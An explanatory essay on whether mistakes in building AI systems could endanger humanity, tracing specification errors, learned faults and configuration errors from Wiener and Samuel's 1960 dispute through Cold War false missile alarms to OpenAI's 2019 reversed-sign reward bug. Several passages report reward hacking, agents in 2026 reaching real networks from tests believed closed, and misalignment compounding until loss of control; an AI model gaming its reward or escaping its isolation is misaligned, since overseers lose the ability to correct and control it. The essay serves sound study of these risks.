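# Could errors in building AI systems endanger humanity, and how soon?

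## Where errors enter an AI system, and what the two positions claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer systems that do work that once required human thought, such as answering questions, writing programs or steering a car. The people who build them make mistakes, and researchers have disagreed for decades about how much harm these mistakes could do once the systems become capable enough. Some argue that mistakes in building a capable AI system could lead to catastrophe without anyone intending it (the argument from error). Others argue that AI able to threaten humanity is so far off that it should not guide present work or policy (the argument from distance). To judge either claim, it helps to know the parts of an AI system and which of them people can get wrong.

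### From code to weights

The best-known AI systems of 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Very little of what such a model can do appears in its code. Engineers write a program that sets up a huge array of numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. The program turns an input into numbers, combines them with the weights through multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into text, which is gibberish while the weights are still random.

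Training changes the weights. The training code feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the word that really came next, and computes one number, the loss, for how wrong the prediction was. Then it moves every weight a little in the direction that would have made the loss smaller:

new weight = old weight − η × (∂loss/∂weight)

The term in brackets is the rate at which the loss would rise if that one weight increased slightly, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The code repeats this update over an enormous body of text. In a later stage, it scores the model's whole answers and shifts the weights towards answers that score well. People have to decide what earns this score, called the reward, but they never choose the weights by hand.

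Developers then add code around the finished model. A language model only takes in text and produces text, so to run a program or open a web page, it needs software that treats some of its output as commands and feeds the results back in. A model that uses such tools to carry out many steps by itself is called an agent. The surrounding software also controls which files the agent may open, which computers it may reach, and when it has to wait for a person's approval.

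### Four kinds of error

A coding error, or bug, is code that does something other than what its author intended. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders of ten items or more, but the programmer types "more than ten". A customer who buys exactly ten pays full price. Anyone who knows the rule can find this mistake by reading the line of code.

A specification error is harder to see because the program correctly follows its specification, but the specification does not capture what the designers wanted. *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) gives the example of a self-driving car that sets off at 125 miles an hour when a passenger tells it to get to the airport as quickly as possible. Someone reading the car's program might find a correct routine for minimising travel time. They would notice the error only if they thought of what was missing, such as the safety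 of pedestrians, and the person who left it out is unlikely to think of it.

Learned faults are unwanted behaviours that a model acquires in training and that aren't written in its code. For example, an office might train a junk-mail filter on a year of its own mail, in which most messages naming a certain bank happened to be frauds. The filter would then throw away the bank's real statements. Reading the code wouldn't reveal the fault, because the code and the instruction to separate junk from other mail are both correct, and the bank's name appears nowhere in the program. People find such faults by testing the model, watching it in use, or trying to work out what groups of weights do, which is still a young science.

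The last kind is the configuration error, in which a system's connections, permissions or restrictions differ from what its operators believe. For example, a family puts a camera over a cot and leaves the sharing setting on "public". The camera's program works as its makers intended, so finding the error means checking what the running system can reach and who can reach it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses Claude in its own work, describes a milder error of a similar kind. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, and Claude tried one setting at a time on the live jobs until it isolated a single obscure debugging flag. The flag didn't give outsiders access, but finding it also required testing the running system.

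One of these kinds of error can lead to another. A coding error in the training program may push the weights the wrong way for weeks, leaving a learned fault in the model. Fixing the bug and restarting the program is enough for ordinary software, but it does not correct a model's weights. The engineers also have to redo some of the training, assuming they notice that anything is wrong.

### Who writes the code now

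AI now writes most of the new code at two of the leading AI companies, although people who argue about programming errors in AI usually picture a human programmer. Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives 25% for 2024 and 50% for the autumn of 2025. By October Pichai had called the 75% figure "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google's staff touch, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

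These are all the companies' own numbers, and both companies sell the tools in question. Anthropic's filing does not define a "contribution", and the company acknowledged that no third party had verified several of its internal metrics, as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. Anthropic's two figures for 2026 also do not reliably show a trend. The figure for May, "more than 80%", was a share of the lines merged into production code. According to a footnote, the company's leaders were already saying 90% or more when scripts and experimental code were included. Some of the rise between May and September could therefore come from a change in what Anthropic counted.

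Still, nobody seriously doubts that AI now writes most of the code at these firms, so most coding errors now come from a model. Specification errors still come largely from people, though the faulty specification may now be an English sentence in a request to Claude rather than a line in a program. Engineers at both companies direct the work and approve the result, so they can also miss errors.

Reviewers now have much more code to check. The average volume of code per Anthropic engineer per day in the three months to the end of September was over 45 times the 2024 average. The company's figure for the typical engineer in the second quarter was eight times, so either output rose very quickly over the summer or the two figures measure somewhat different things. Volume is also a poor measure of useful work, as Anthropic cautioned. But if an engineer's output grows 45-fold, the rate of errors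 per line has to fall to about 2% of what it was to keep the total number of errors from rising. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change as well. When the company ran that reviewer over its past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website. Very good engineers had missed those bugs, so this is a real gain, but the tool would still have missed about two thirds of them.

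Google's figures are more encouraging. In the four weeks after it released Gemini 4 Argon, its engineers submitted 30% more changes and had to reverse a third fewer of them, according to Pichai's remarks in Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. If he meant the number of reversals, reversals per change fell by about half. Four weeks is a short time, and Mint adds that the figures do not show how much of the improvement is due to AI. They also cover only the mistakes that somebody noticed. A change that sets a training reward slightly wrong might stay in the codebase for a long time before anyone had reason to reverse it.

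When an AI model writes some of the code and data used to train its successor, it can pass on its own learned faults, a route for error that did not exist when only humans did this work. Anthropic describes one possible future in which the rare misalignment in present models (the pursuit of ends their designers or users did not intend) compounds as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. In another, the models are aligned well enough to find solutions people have missed. Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told investors in a filing that it does not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive generations of models without meaningful human oversight or understanding. Yet the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as a plan centered on "closing the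 loop", or having each Claude help build the next. Anthropic can follow such a plan consistently with its statement to investors only as long as people keep up with what Claude is doing.

### "Grown, not crafted"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the danger comes from how modern AI is made, even if no one makes a mistake in the ordinary sense. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) describes modern AI as "grown, not crafted". Unlike traditional software, which consists of instructions that people wrote, a modern model consists mainly of hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights produced by training. The book concludes that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with anything like present methods and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", as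 quoted in a Lawfare review. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they consider loss of control the default outcome.

Engineers train an AI system's weights rather than writing them, so they cannot install a goal directly. They can only reward behaviour and hope that the goal behind it is the one they had in mind. But being "grown, not crafted" does not by itself make a system dangerous, just as wheat has so far given farmers little trouble even though they cannot read its genome. The conclusion that AI endangers humanity also requires showing that training tends to produce the wrong goals, and that a system with wrong goals would become too capable for people to stop.

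The obvious reply is that a model is still software under its makers' control. They choose the data, write or approve the training code, and decide which machines the model runs on, and they can retrain, restrict or delete it. Pichai made roughly this argument to Alex Kantrowitz in the interview *Sundar Pichai*. He said that Google does not rely on alignment alone. It also isolates its models, monitors them in real time so that staff can step in when something unexpected happens, and lets customers decide what data a model may see. He also said that alignment research has "clear gaps" and that it is reasonable to be worried.

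The two sides are partly talking about different parts of the system. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the weights, which nobody can check line by line, while Pichai is right about the surrounding code, which people can check. But if the makers cannot be sure what a model will do, Pichai's reply leaves safety dependent on isolation and monitoring, which is where configuration errors occur. In 2026, agents at more than one company reached real networks from tests that their operators believed were closed.

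### Loss of control and existential threat

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. It can be brief and local, as it would be if a trading program malfunctioned for ten minutes while its owners tried to shut it off. An existential threat is a danger of human extinction, irreversible collapse, or irreversible loss of human control. Most conceivable losses of control are not existential, because they would have to be very large and permanent, or do irreparable damage before they ended. Evidence that people temporarily lost control of a system therefore gives some support to the argument from error, but does not by itself show a threat to humanity.

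### Bugs first, superintelligence later

In October 2015, when public worry about superintelligence was high, Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz published an article in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, that makes a good case for putting nearer problems first. Dietterich was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, and Horvitz, of Microsoft Research, was a former president. They urged their colleagues to concentrate on five classes of risk, listing programming errors first. The others were cyberattacks, instructions that a machine follows too literally (the airport example), badly managed handovers between machine and human operator, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth.

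They were doubtful about the larger fear. They wrote that the field had made "surprisingly little progress" towards general intelligence, and that a runaway process of machines designing ever cleverer machines ran counter to what computer scientists understood about the limits of learning and reasoning algorithms. They allowed that self-design might still bring significant jumps in ability. They also wrote that computer scientists must go on investigating the possible loss of control of machine intelligence, even if they judge the risks to be, in their best-known phrase on the subject, "very small and far in the future". Because of the "even if", the sentence doesn't commit them to that estimate. The surrounding sentences suggest that they probably did more or less hold that view in 2015, but they didn't offer it as an excuse for neglecting the risks.

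Their near-term list also overlaps with the long-term worry. Under programming errors, they included the problem of guaranteeing that systems built by machine learning behave properly, which covers learned faults. They also noted that many dystopian stories about superintelligence are variations on the problem of a system taking instructions too literally. They proposed testing AI software as carefully as engineers test autopilots and spacecraft, and adding a layer that watches the system's actions and steps in when they depart from the designer's intentions. Eleven years later, Pichai gave Kantrowitz much the same answer.

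Dietterich and Horvitz also imagined a case that fits neither half of their division, in which an autonomous system has access to dangerous resources such as large weapons systems, major parts of the world's financial markets, or devices that could synthesise biologically active molecules by the billion. Without careful human oversight and failsafe mechanisms, such a system could be especially dangerous. It "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks", so an ordinary bug might be enough to cause serious harm.

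### Mechanism and date

The argument from error is about a mechanism: whether there is a path from a mistake to a catastrophe. The argument from distance is mainly about a date and a probability. A rough formula keeps them apart:

P(catastrophe through error by year T) = P(a sufficiently dangerous system exists by T) × P(an error in it leads to catastrophe, given that it exists)

People who make the argument from error believe the second factor is not negligible. Those who make the argument from distance believe the first factor is tiny for any T worth planning around; the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is an example. To use invented numbers, if the second factor is 20%, then a first factor of 1% for the next decade gives a product of 0.2%, and a first factor of 90% for the next century gives 18%. Someone could accept all of these figures and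 agree with both camps. Someone could also reject both, by expecting very capable AI soon and expecting its makers to catch their mistakes in time.

The second part of the argument from distance is that the danger *should not guide present work*. The date alone does not support this conclusion, which also depends on how long the preparations take. If people needed thirty years to learn how to check a set of weights for bad behaviour, and the danger were twenty-five years away, they would already be late. Dietterich and Horvitz seem to have thought the danger remote and still asked for research on it.

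Dietterich and Horvitz's remark about dangerous resources also complicates forecasts of when AI could endanger humanity. The first factor in the formula concerns a "sufficiently dangerous" system, and most people who put the date far off have in mind a sufficiently intelligent one. But a mediocre system becomes dangerous when somebody connects it to a weapon. Forecasts of progress in AI research can't predict when that will happen, because it depends on what the owners of weapons decide. It is uncertain how much this adds to the threat to humanity as a whole. Dietterich and Horvitz claimed only that such a system would pose risks, and a disaster with a market or even a weapons system could be terrible and still fall well short of ending humanity.

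## Wiener against Samuel in 1960, and the false missile alarms of 1979 to 1983

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), presented an early version of the argument from error at a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959. *Science* published it in May 1960 and a reply by Arthur Samuel of IBM that September. Wiener had relied heavily on the example of a checkers-playing program, which Samuel had written.

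### What Wiener argued

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People took this to mean that humans can always correct a machine. He thought they were wrong, at least about machines that learn.

The simplest checkers machine scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and mobility, each with a fixed weight, and makes the move with the highest score. Anyone who finds its weak spot can beat it the same way every time. A learning machine also reviews earlier games and works out which weights fit the games it won, so the old tricks may stop working. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, a checkers machine played markedly better than its programmer, using tactics and even weights the programmer might not have foreseen. He wrote that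 such machines "escape from the completely effective control of the man who has made them".

Wiener granted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build, but a fast machine may finish its task before they do. An off switch doesn't solve this problem, because the owners may not know that they should use it. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have perfectly good muscles but be unable to stand because he can't sense the position of his body.

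Wiener also worried about the purpose people give the machine. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't make it stop. Wiener pointed out that even if the right spell had been somewhere in his master's library, the boy might have drowned while searching for it. The broom does exactly what it was ordered to do, but the order didn't include when to stop. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could ruin its owner by making unsalable bottles for six months before he found out. Wiener had been saying this for a decade. In an unpublished 1949 newspaper essay, quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he predicted that machines would do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do".

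Wiener's gravest example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Its builders couldn't train it on real nuclear wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. They would have to train it on war games, and somebody would have to write the rules for winning. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the nation's survival to "win a nominal victory on points". This is a specification error, and a modern researcher would also recognise it as reward hacking.

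Wiener's warning was for people who use a machine that they can't effectively interfere with once it is running. They had better be quite sure, he wrote, that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". He didn't claim that learning machines lead to disaster in general. He expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time, but thought that speed and precision alone could make a machine dangerous. Dietterich and Horvitz similarly wrote in 2015 that a system need not be particularly intelligent to pose risks.

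### Samuel's reply, tested on his own program

Samuel replied, in passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from an infrequent malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules he specified. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion too.

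A year earlier, Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, had described the program in enough detail to check this claim against it. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it might reach with a formula of this kind:

score = piece advantage + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

Each x measures a feature of the board, such as mobility, and each w is that feature's weight. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features that he thought might matter. The program selected 16 of them and determined how heavily each should count and whether it was good or bad for the player.

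The program adjusted its formula by comparing two scores. It scored the board before a move, then looked ahead to score the new position after the next exchange of moves. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so the features that had counted in the program's favour gained weight; if it was lower, they lost weight. Every eight moves or so, the program also replaced a feature that seemed useless with another from the reserve list. It played against a copy of itself that kept its formula fixed during each game, and when the learning player won, the copy took over the improved formula.

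Samuel knew every one of these rules but couldn't have predicted what they would produce. In the first 28 games, at least twenty different features held the top weight at some point. Two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed, meaning the program had switched between treating them as advantages and as drawbacks. It never learned to play conventionally. It became good at the middle of the game, but after 28 games it still couldn't win a standard ending with two kings against one. Early versions also had faults that Samuel discovered only by running them. One swung back and forth like an electrical circuit with a delayed feedback loop, and opponents could fool another by playing badly.

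So the dispute depends on which of two meanings "put in" has. Everything the program did followed from Samuel's instructions and the games it played, so in one sense nothing came out that he and its opponents hadn't put in. Wiener had already conceded that people can perhaps trace such things eventually. But Samuel had not knowingly put in the weights. He had to run the program to learn what they were, so the checkers program supports Wiener on what a programmer can foresee.

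The checkers program partly supports Samuel's position on goals. He set the piece-advantage term by hand, and the program could not change it. He described the term's sign as "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". Reversing the sign, he noted, would make the program play "give-away" checkers, in which the object is to lose one's pieces, and practice would only make it better at losing them. The programmer therefore did control the goal, but one wrong symbol would have given a capable learning program the opposite goal, and nothing in the learning procedure would have corrected the error.

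Samuel also noted a flaw in his own learning rule in a footnote. The rule rewarded a formula for giving the same score early and late in a line of play. A formula that counted the squares on the checkerboard would do this perfectly, since the number never changes, but would be useless for choosing moves. The fixed piece-advantage term prevented that. This is an early case of someone noticing that a learning program could satisfy his measure of success without doing what he wanted. Noticing it took a very careful man looking for flaws in a system with a few dozen parts.

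Even Samuel missed a programming error that, for part of the second series of tests, switched off the procedure by which the copy adopted the better formula. As a result, he couldn't strictly compare the results with those of the first series. It is debatable whether this counts as one of the malfunctions he called "infrequent", since a bug is something the programmer put in, though unintentionally.

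Wiener returned to Samuel's program a few years later in *God and Golem, Inc*. He argued that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's habits, he should have had no difficulty beating it, yet for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently. This argument is weaker than it looks. According to Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, Samuel told a *Fortune* writer that the machine won through memory, accuracy and speed, doing in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. A person can understand such a machine's method completely and still lose to it. But if people can't follow the analysis in time to judge it, Samuel's explanation supports most of what Wiener had said about speed.

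The program Wiener and Samuel were discussing was not a very strong checkers player. Wiener acknowledged that Samuel was no expert and could beat it again after some practice, although according to Burck it was still winning consistently in 1964. In the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer writes that its one famous victory, over Robert Nealey in 1962, owed a great deal to Nealey's mistakes. In 1966 it lost all eight of its games against the two players in the world championship match. Samuel conceded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that it still could not outplay masters. A program can surprise its author and still be mediocre, so Wiener's checkers example is not by itself a sign of imminent machine dominance.

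### What is left of Samuel's view

Samuel kept to his position for the rest of his career. Artificial intelligence was "neither a myth nor a threat to man", according to the abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*. Two years later he told Burck that machines would one day modify their own rules and even design better machines. But people would first have to show them how, he said, so people would always have to understand more than the machines did.

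Samuel allowed one apparent exception: a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of its makers. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells connect. He was probably right that nobody could copy a brain. But in 1959 he had described another approach, in which a randomly connected network learns through reward and punishment, and said it should lead to general-purpose learning machines once the networks were far larger. Today's language models descend from that approach. Their builders did not first have to understand how to do what the models do, so the safeguard Samuel relied on in 1964 has largely gone.

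Samuel's claim that a machine has no will of its own holds up much better, at least for the machines he knew. His checkers program had no goals beyond the game and took no steps to avoid being switched off. Wiener invited the objection by comparing machines to clever slaves and citing the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's prediction that machines would come to dominate people. But Wiener's main argument doesn't require machines to have a will, since the broom in the fable endangers the boy without wanting him to drown.

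In March 1981 Samuel sent comments on Wiener's work to the mathematician P. R. Masani. Samuel (1981) accused the later Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation", called his fears largely unjustified, and complained that people who shared them were blaming the computer for human failings. He preferred the Wiener of 1952, who had written that the dangers of the machine were those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel meant this as reassurance, but someone who makes the argument from error could agree with it, since that argument is about human failings. How much harm those failings can do depends on what people have connected to the machine, and by 1981 the United States and the Soviet Union had connected computers to their nuclear forces.

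### Three false attacks

The computers that warned of nuclear attack did not learn and could not launch a weapon. They combined reports from satellites and radars and showed the result to officers, who had to decide whether to alert their leaders. The officers had very little time, because a missile from the other side's territory took about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps ten minutes. In his memoir *From the Shadows*, Robert Gates, who worked in the White House in 1979 and later ran the CIA, writes that the American president had three to seven minutes after a launch to decide on retaliation.

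On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. So did screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, explained in its 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* that simulated data from a software test had entered the live warning system. This was a configuration error, since the operators believed that the test and live systems were separate. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no launches, and ended the alarm after about six minutes. NORAD later built a separate site for testing software.

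A part worth less than a dollar caused the next false alarm, in the early hours of 3 June 1980. Displays at the bomber headquarters showed two missiles coming from submarines, then many more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. But NORAD's own screens showed no attack, the numbers elsewhere changed with no sensible pattern, and the sensors again detected nothing. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated for the Senate Armed Services Committee that autumn, reported that engineers left the equipment as it was in the hope of catching the fault, and that it produced another false warning of an attack three days later.

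The fault was in a 46-cent chip in a device that passed messages from NORAD to the other command posts. As a safety measure, NORAD continually sent test messages to show that the line was working. These had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the failing chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Samuel could fairly call this a malfunction. But it was dangerous because the test messages used the format of a real warning and nothing checked that outgoing messages matched the information NORAD held. In both respects, the system worked as its designers had specified.

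The Soviet alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, at a bunker south of Moscow that received data from a new set of warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors within minutes that it was a false alarm. He explained to the journalist David Hoffman, who tells the story in *The Dead Hand*, that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. He admitted that he had not been certain. Soviet radars could not yet have detected missiles over the horizon, and when enough time had passed for missiles to come into view, the radars detected none.

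Geoffrey Forden, Pavel Podvig and Theodore Postol explained the cause in *False Alarm, Nuclear Danger*, a 2000 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The sun, the satellite and the American missile fields had lined up so that sunlight glinted off high clouds, and the system registered the glints as rocket exhaust. Its designers had evidently either not anticipated that alignment or believed they had dealt with it.

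### How reassuring are the alarms?

People who distrust talk of catastrophe can point out that the safeguards worked every time. The warning system did not depend on any one computer, and the sensors that contradicted the false reports did not share the fault that caused them. The officers were also more sceptical than popular accounts suggest. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980 on which American officers conferred about a possible threat, so by then they had plenty of practice at ruling one out. When Petrov received an award in 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that neither country would have used nuclear weapons on the basis of a single warning system. The mission had an obvious interest in saying so, but procedures on both sides did call for confirmation.

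Still, engineers had built these systems for the most important task their governments could give them, and the systems failed in ways that nobody had foreseen. Repairing one fault did not prevent the next, which was in a different part of the machinery. Recognizing the alarms as false also depended on circumstances that might have been absent in a more serious crisis. Petrov would have found a false report of two hundred missiles harder to dismiss than a report of five. If the June alarm had come during a confrontation, when Washington expected an attack, the officers might have read the confused numbers less calmly.

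The record is too short to settle how safe the system was. Counting the repeat on 6 June, there were four false alarms and no war. If each alarm of this kind has an independent chance p of leading to war, the probability of getting through all four without one is (1 − p)⁴. That stays above 5% until p reaches about 53%, so by the usual statistical standard the four alarms don't rule out even a 50% chance of war per alarm. Counting all 147 of the American conferences as trials lowers the limit to about 2%, but many of those concerned Soviet test launches and other events that were much easier to dismiss. The true figure was probably far below either limit, because there were good reasons why the alarms would not lead to war. But that judgement has to come from studying the safeguards. The absence of a nuclear war is weak evidence by itself, partly because few people would have survived one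 to write about it.

The alarms support Wiener on error and speed. They also show why his condition about interference matters, because people could still interfere at every stage. Samuel's point that machines have no will of their own helps to explain why those people succeeded. Nothing in the system acted to hide the chip's fault, or to keep up the false warning once an officer had telephoned a radar station. A safeguard that works against passive faults may not work as well against a system that pursues its own aims, and the alarms offer no evidence about that case.

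### Parnas and the system nobody could try out

In 1983, the year of the Soviet alarm, President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a defence that would shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. Computers would have to find the missiles, tell them from decoys and assign weapons to them, with almost no time for people to step in. David Parnas, a leading software engineer who had worked on military aircraft programs, joined a panel advising on the computing. He resigned in June 1985 and published his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

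Parnas argued that even if programmers could write the software, nobody could have good grounds to trust it. An engineer who tests a bridge under a heavy load can assume that it will also carry a somewhat lighter one, because its behaviour changes smoothly. Software doesn't behave this way, and one changed digit can send it down a path that no test has covered. Large programs therefore become reliable mainly as people use them and correct the errors they find. A missile defence could never go through this process, because its designers would not know the attacker's decoys and tactics in advance, they could not rehearse against a realistic nuclear attack, and the battle would be over before anyone could fix a bug. Wiener had made the same observation about his war machine in 1960.

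The other members of the panel, known as the Eastport Group, replied in December 1985. They agreed that some of the proposed designs were unworkable, especially those that relied on tight central coordination, and recommended a looser design in which groups of weapons could operate largely on their own and the failure of one would not disable the rest. Engineers could then test one group at a time and infer from the results how the whole system would behave. This is a good answer to the worry that a single bug might disable everything, but it helps less against an attacker's surprises, because the same decoy might work against every group running the same software. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment took a view closer to Parnas's, judging that there was a significant probability of catastrophic failure the first time the defence was used in a real war.

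The government never built the full system, so nobody found out. The US did use a much smaller missile defence in 1991, when its Patriot batteries tried to shoot down Iraqi Scud missiles. The General Accounting Office examined one failure in its 1992 report *Patriot Missile Defense*. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and because it could not store one tenth exactly in binary, it lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each tick. This hardly mattered over a few hours, and the designers had expected the batteries to move often and run only for short periods. The battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so its timing was off by a third of a second. On 25 February it searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud and didn't fire. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

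Users found the bug in the field, much as Parnas would have expected. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli data had shown that the Patriot lost accuracy after eight hours of running. Programmers had already written a correction when the attack came, but it reached Dhahran a day later, on 26 February.

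## Small mistakes in training: a reversed sign in 2019 and insecure code in 2025

Arthur Samuel noted in 1959 that reversing one sign would make his checkers program practise losing. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI, which later built ChatGPT, accidentally reversed a sign in a program that trained a language model.

### A bad night at OpenAI

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried to make GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million weights, write text people like. In one task, the model read a short passage from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens (words or pieces of words). Paid labelers compared four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. They were told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative and not to choose it, however cheerful it was.

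Training required two million continuations, far more than the labelers could read. So the team used several thousand of the labelers' choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores a continuation higher the more likely a labeler is to pick it. The team then trained GPT-2 using those scores.

Someone reorganising the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The researchers were asleep while the program ran and noticed the problem only after training had finished. By then, the model wrote only sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the passage it was continuing. OpenAI's blog post about the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

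The researchers suggested a remedy from car factories. Any Toyota worker who sees a fault can pull a cord to stop the production line, and a similar mechanism would have let any labeler stop the training. The suggestion makes sense only if labelers were reading the model's output while it trained. If they were, they probably saw the problem hours before anyone who could fix it did.

### Why the model stayed fluent

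The authors called the bug remarkable because a reversed reward usually produces nonsense. The reason it didn't here lies in the score that the training was meant to maximise:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the passage, y is the continuation, and r is the reward model's score. ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original GPT-2 would write y after x, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training would. The second term penalizes the model for writing something more often than the original would, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over everything the model writes is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how far the model has drifted from ordinary text.

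The penalty is there because the reward model can easily give nonsense a high score. Without the penalty, even with every sign correct, GPT-2 came to produce high-scoring strings of words such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

The best possible model under this formula has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)

The new probability of each continuation is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. An example with invented numbers shows what happens when r changes sign. Suppose β is 0.5 and there are only three possible continuations.

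| Continuation | Original probability | Reward r | After correct training | After training with r reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70% | 0 | 24.6% | 14.7% |
| Happy | 29% | +1 | 75.4% | 0.8% |
| Explicit | 1% | −3 | about 0.001% | about 85% |

Correct training multiplies the explicit continuation's share by e^(−6), or about 0.0025, before rescaling. With the sign of r reversed, training multiplies it by e^6, or about 403. In both cases the factor is applied to the original probability, so the model still writes fluent English.

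If the bug had reversed the whole formula, the penalty would have become a bonus for text the original GPT-2 was very unlikely to write. GPT-2 had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^113 possible continuations of 24 tokens, and their average probability is about 10^(−113). With β at 0.5, a continuation with that probability would earn a bonus of about 130 points. The explicit continuation in the example would earn 3 points for its reversed reward and about 2 for being unlikely. The bug would have broken the program in an ordinary way, and the model would have ended up writing gibberish.

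But the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. A forum author who goes by the name Writer gives a plausible reconstruction in the script of a video about the incident. If the code first combined the reward and the penalty with the wrong sign between them, and then reversed the total, the reward changed sign once and the penalty twice:

−( r + β log(π/ρ) ) = −r − β log(π/ρ)

OpenAI has not published the exact details, so the popular version, in which one researcher deleted one minus sign, is a guess. (The paper's printed formula for training the reward model also lacks a minus sign that it needs, which evidently did no harm.)

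The pull towards ordinary text kept the output grammatical but was never strong enough to keep it decent. In the published version of this task, the team adjusted β to hold the divergence at about 10. A model that wrote only one kind of text, and otherwise resembled GPT-2, would have a divergence of log(1/p), where p is how often GPT-2 wrote that kind of text. A divergence of 10 therefore allows a model to write only the kind of text that GPT-2 wrote once in 22,000 times.

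Anyone who knew about the two sign changes could have predicted the outcome with a line of algebra. The programmers didn't know about them and found out from the output. As with Samuel's checkers program, the result was surprising because the programmers didn't know what they had written, and it stopped being surprising once somebody read the code.

### Could a sign error be worse than extinction?

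The incident led to an argument on an internet forum about the risks of AI. If developers built a very capable system with a detailed and accurate picture of what people value, a bug could make it pursue the opposite. A powerful system that was indifferent to people might kill them because they were in its way, but one with reversed values might keep them alive to make them suffer. Some participants thought that even a one-in-30,000 chance of this was far too high.

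Others replied that the bug would be very easy to notice. A system training on a reversed reward would behave badly while it was still weak, and its developers would switch it off. One participant, who had made this mistake many times, said the system usually fails to learn anything. That person estimated a chance of under one in a million that a sign error in a system trained from scratch would kill everyone before anybody noticed. Others observed that a reversed sign would lead to the worst possible outcome only if nearly everything else went right. If the system's picture of human values were inaccurate, reversing it would produce some other wrong goal, which might be fatal but would have no particular connection with suffering.

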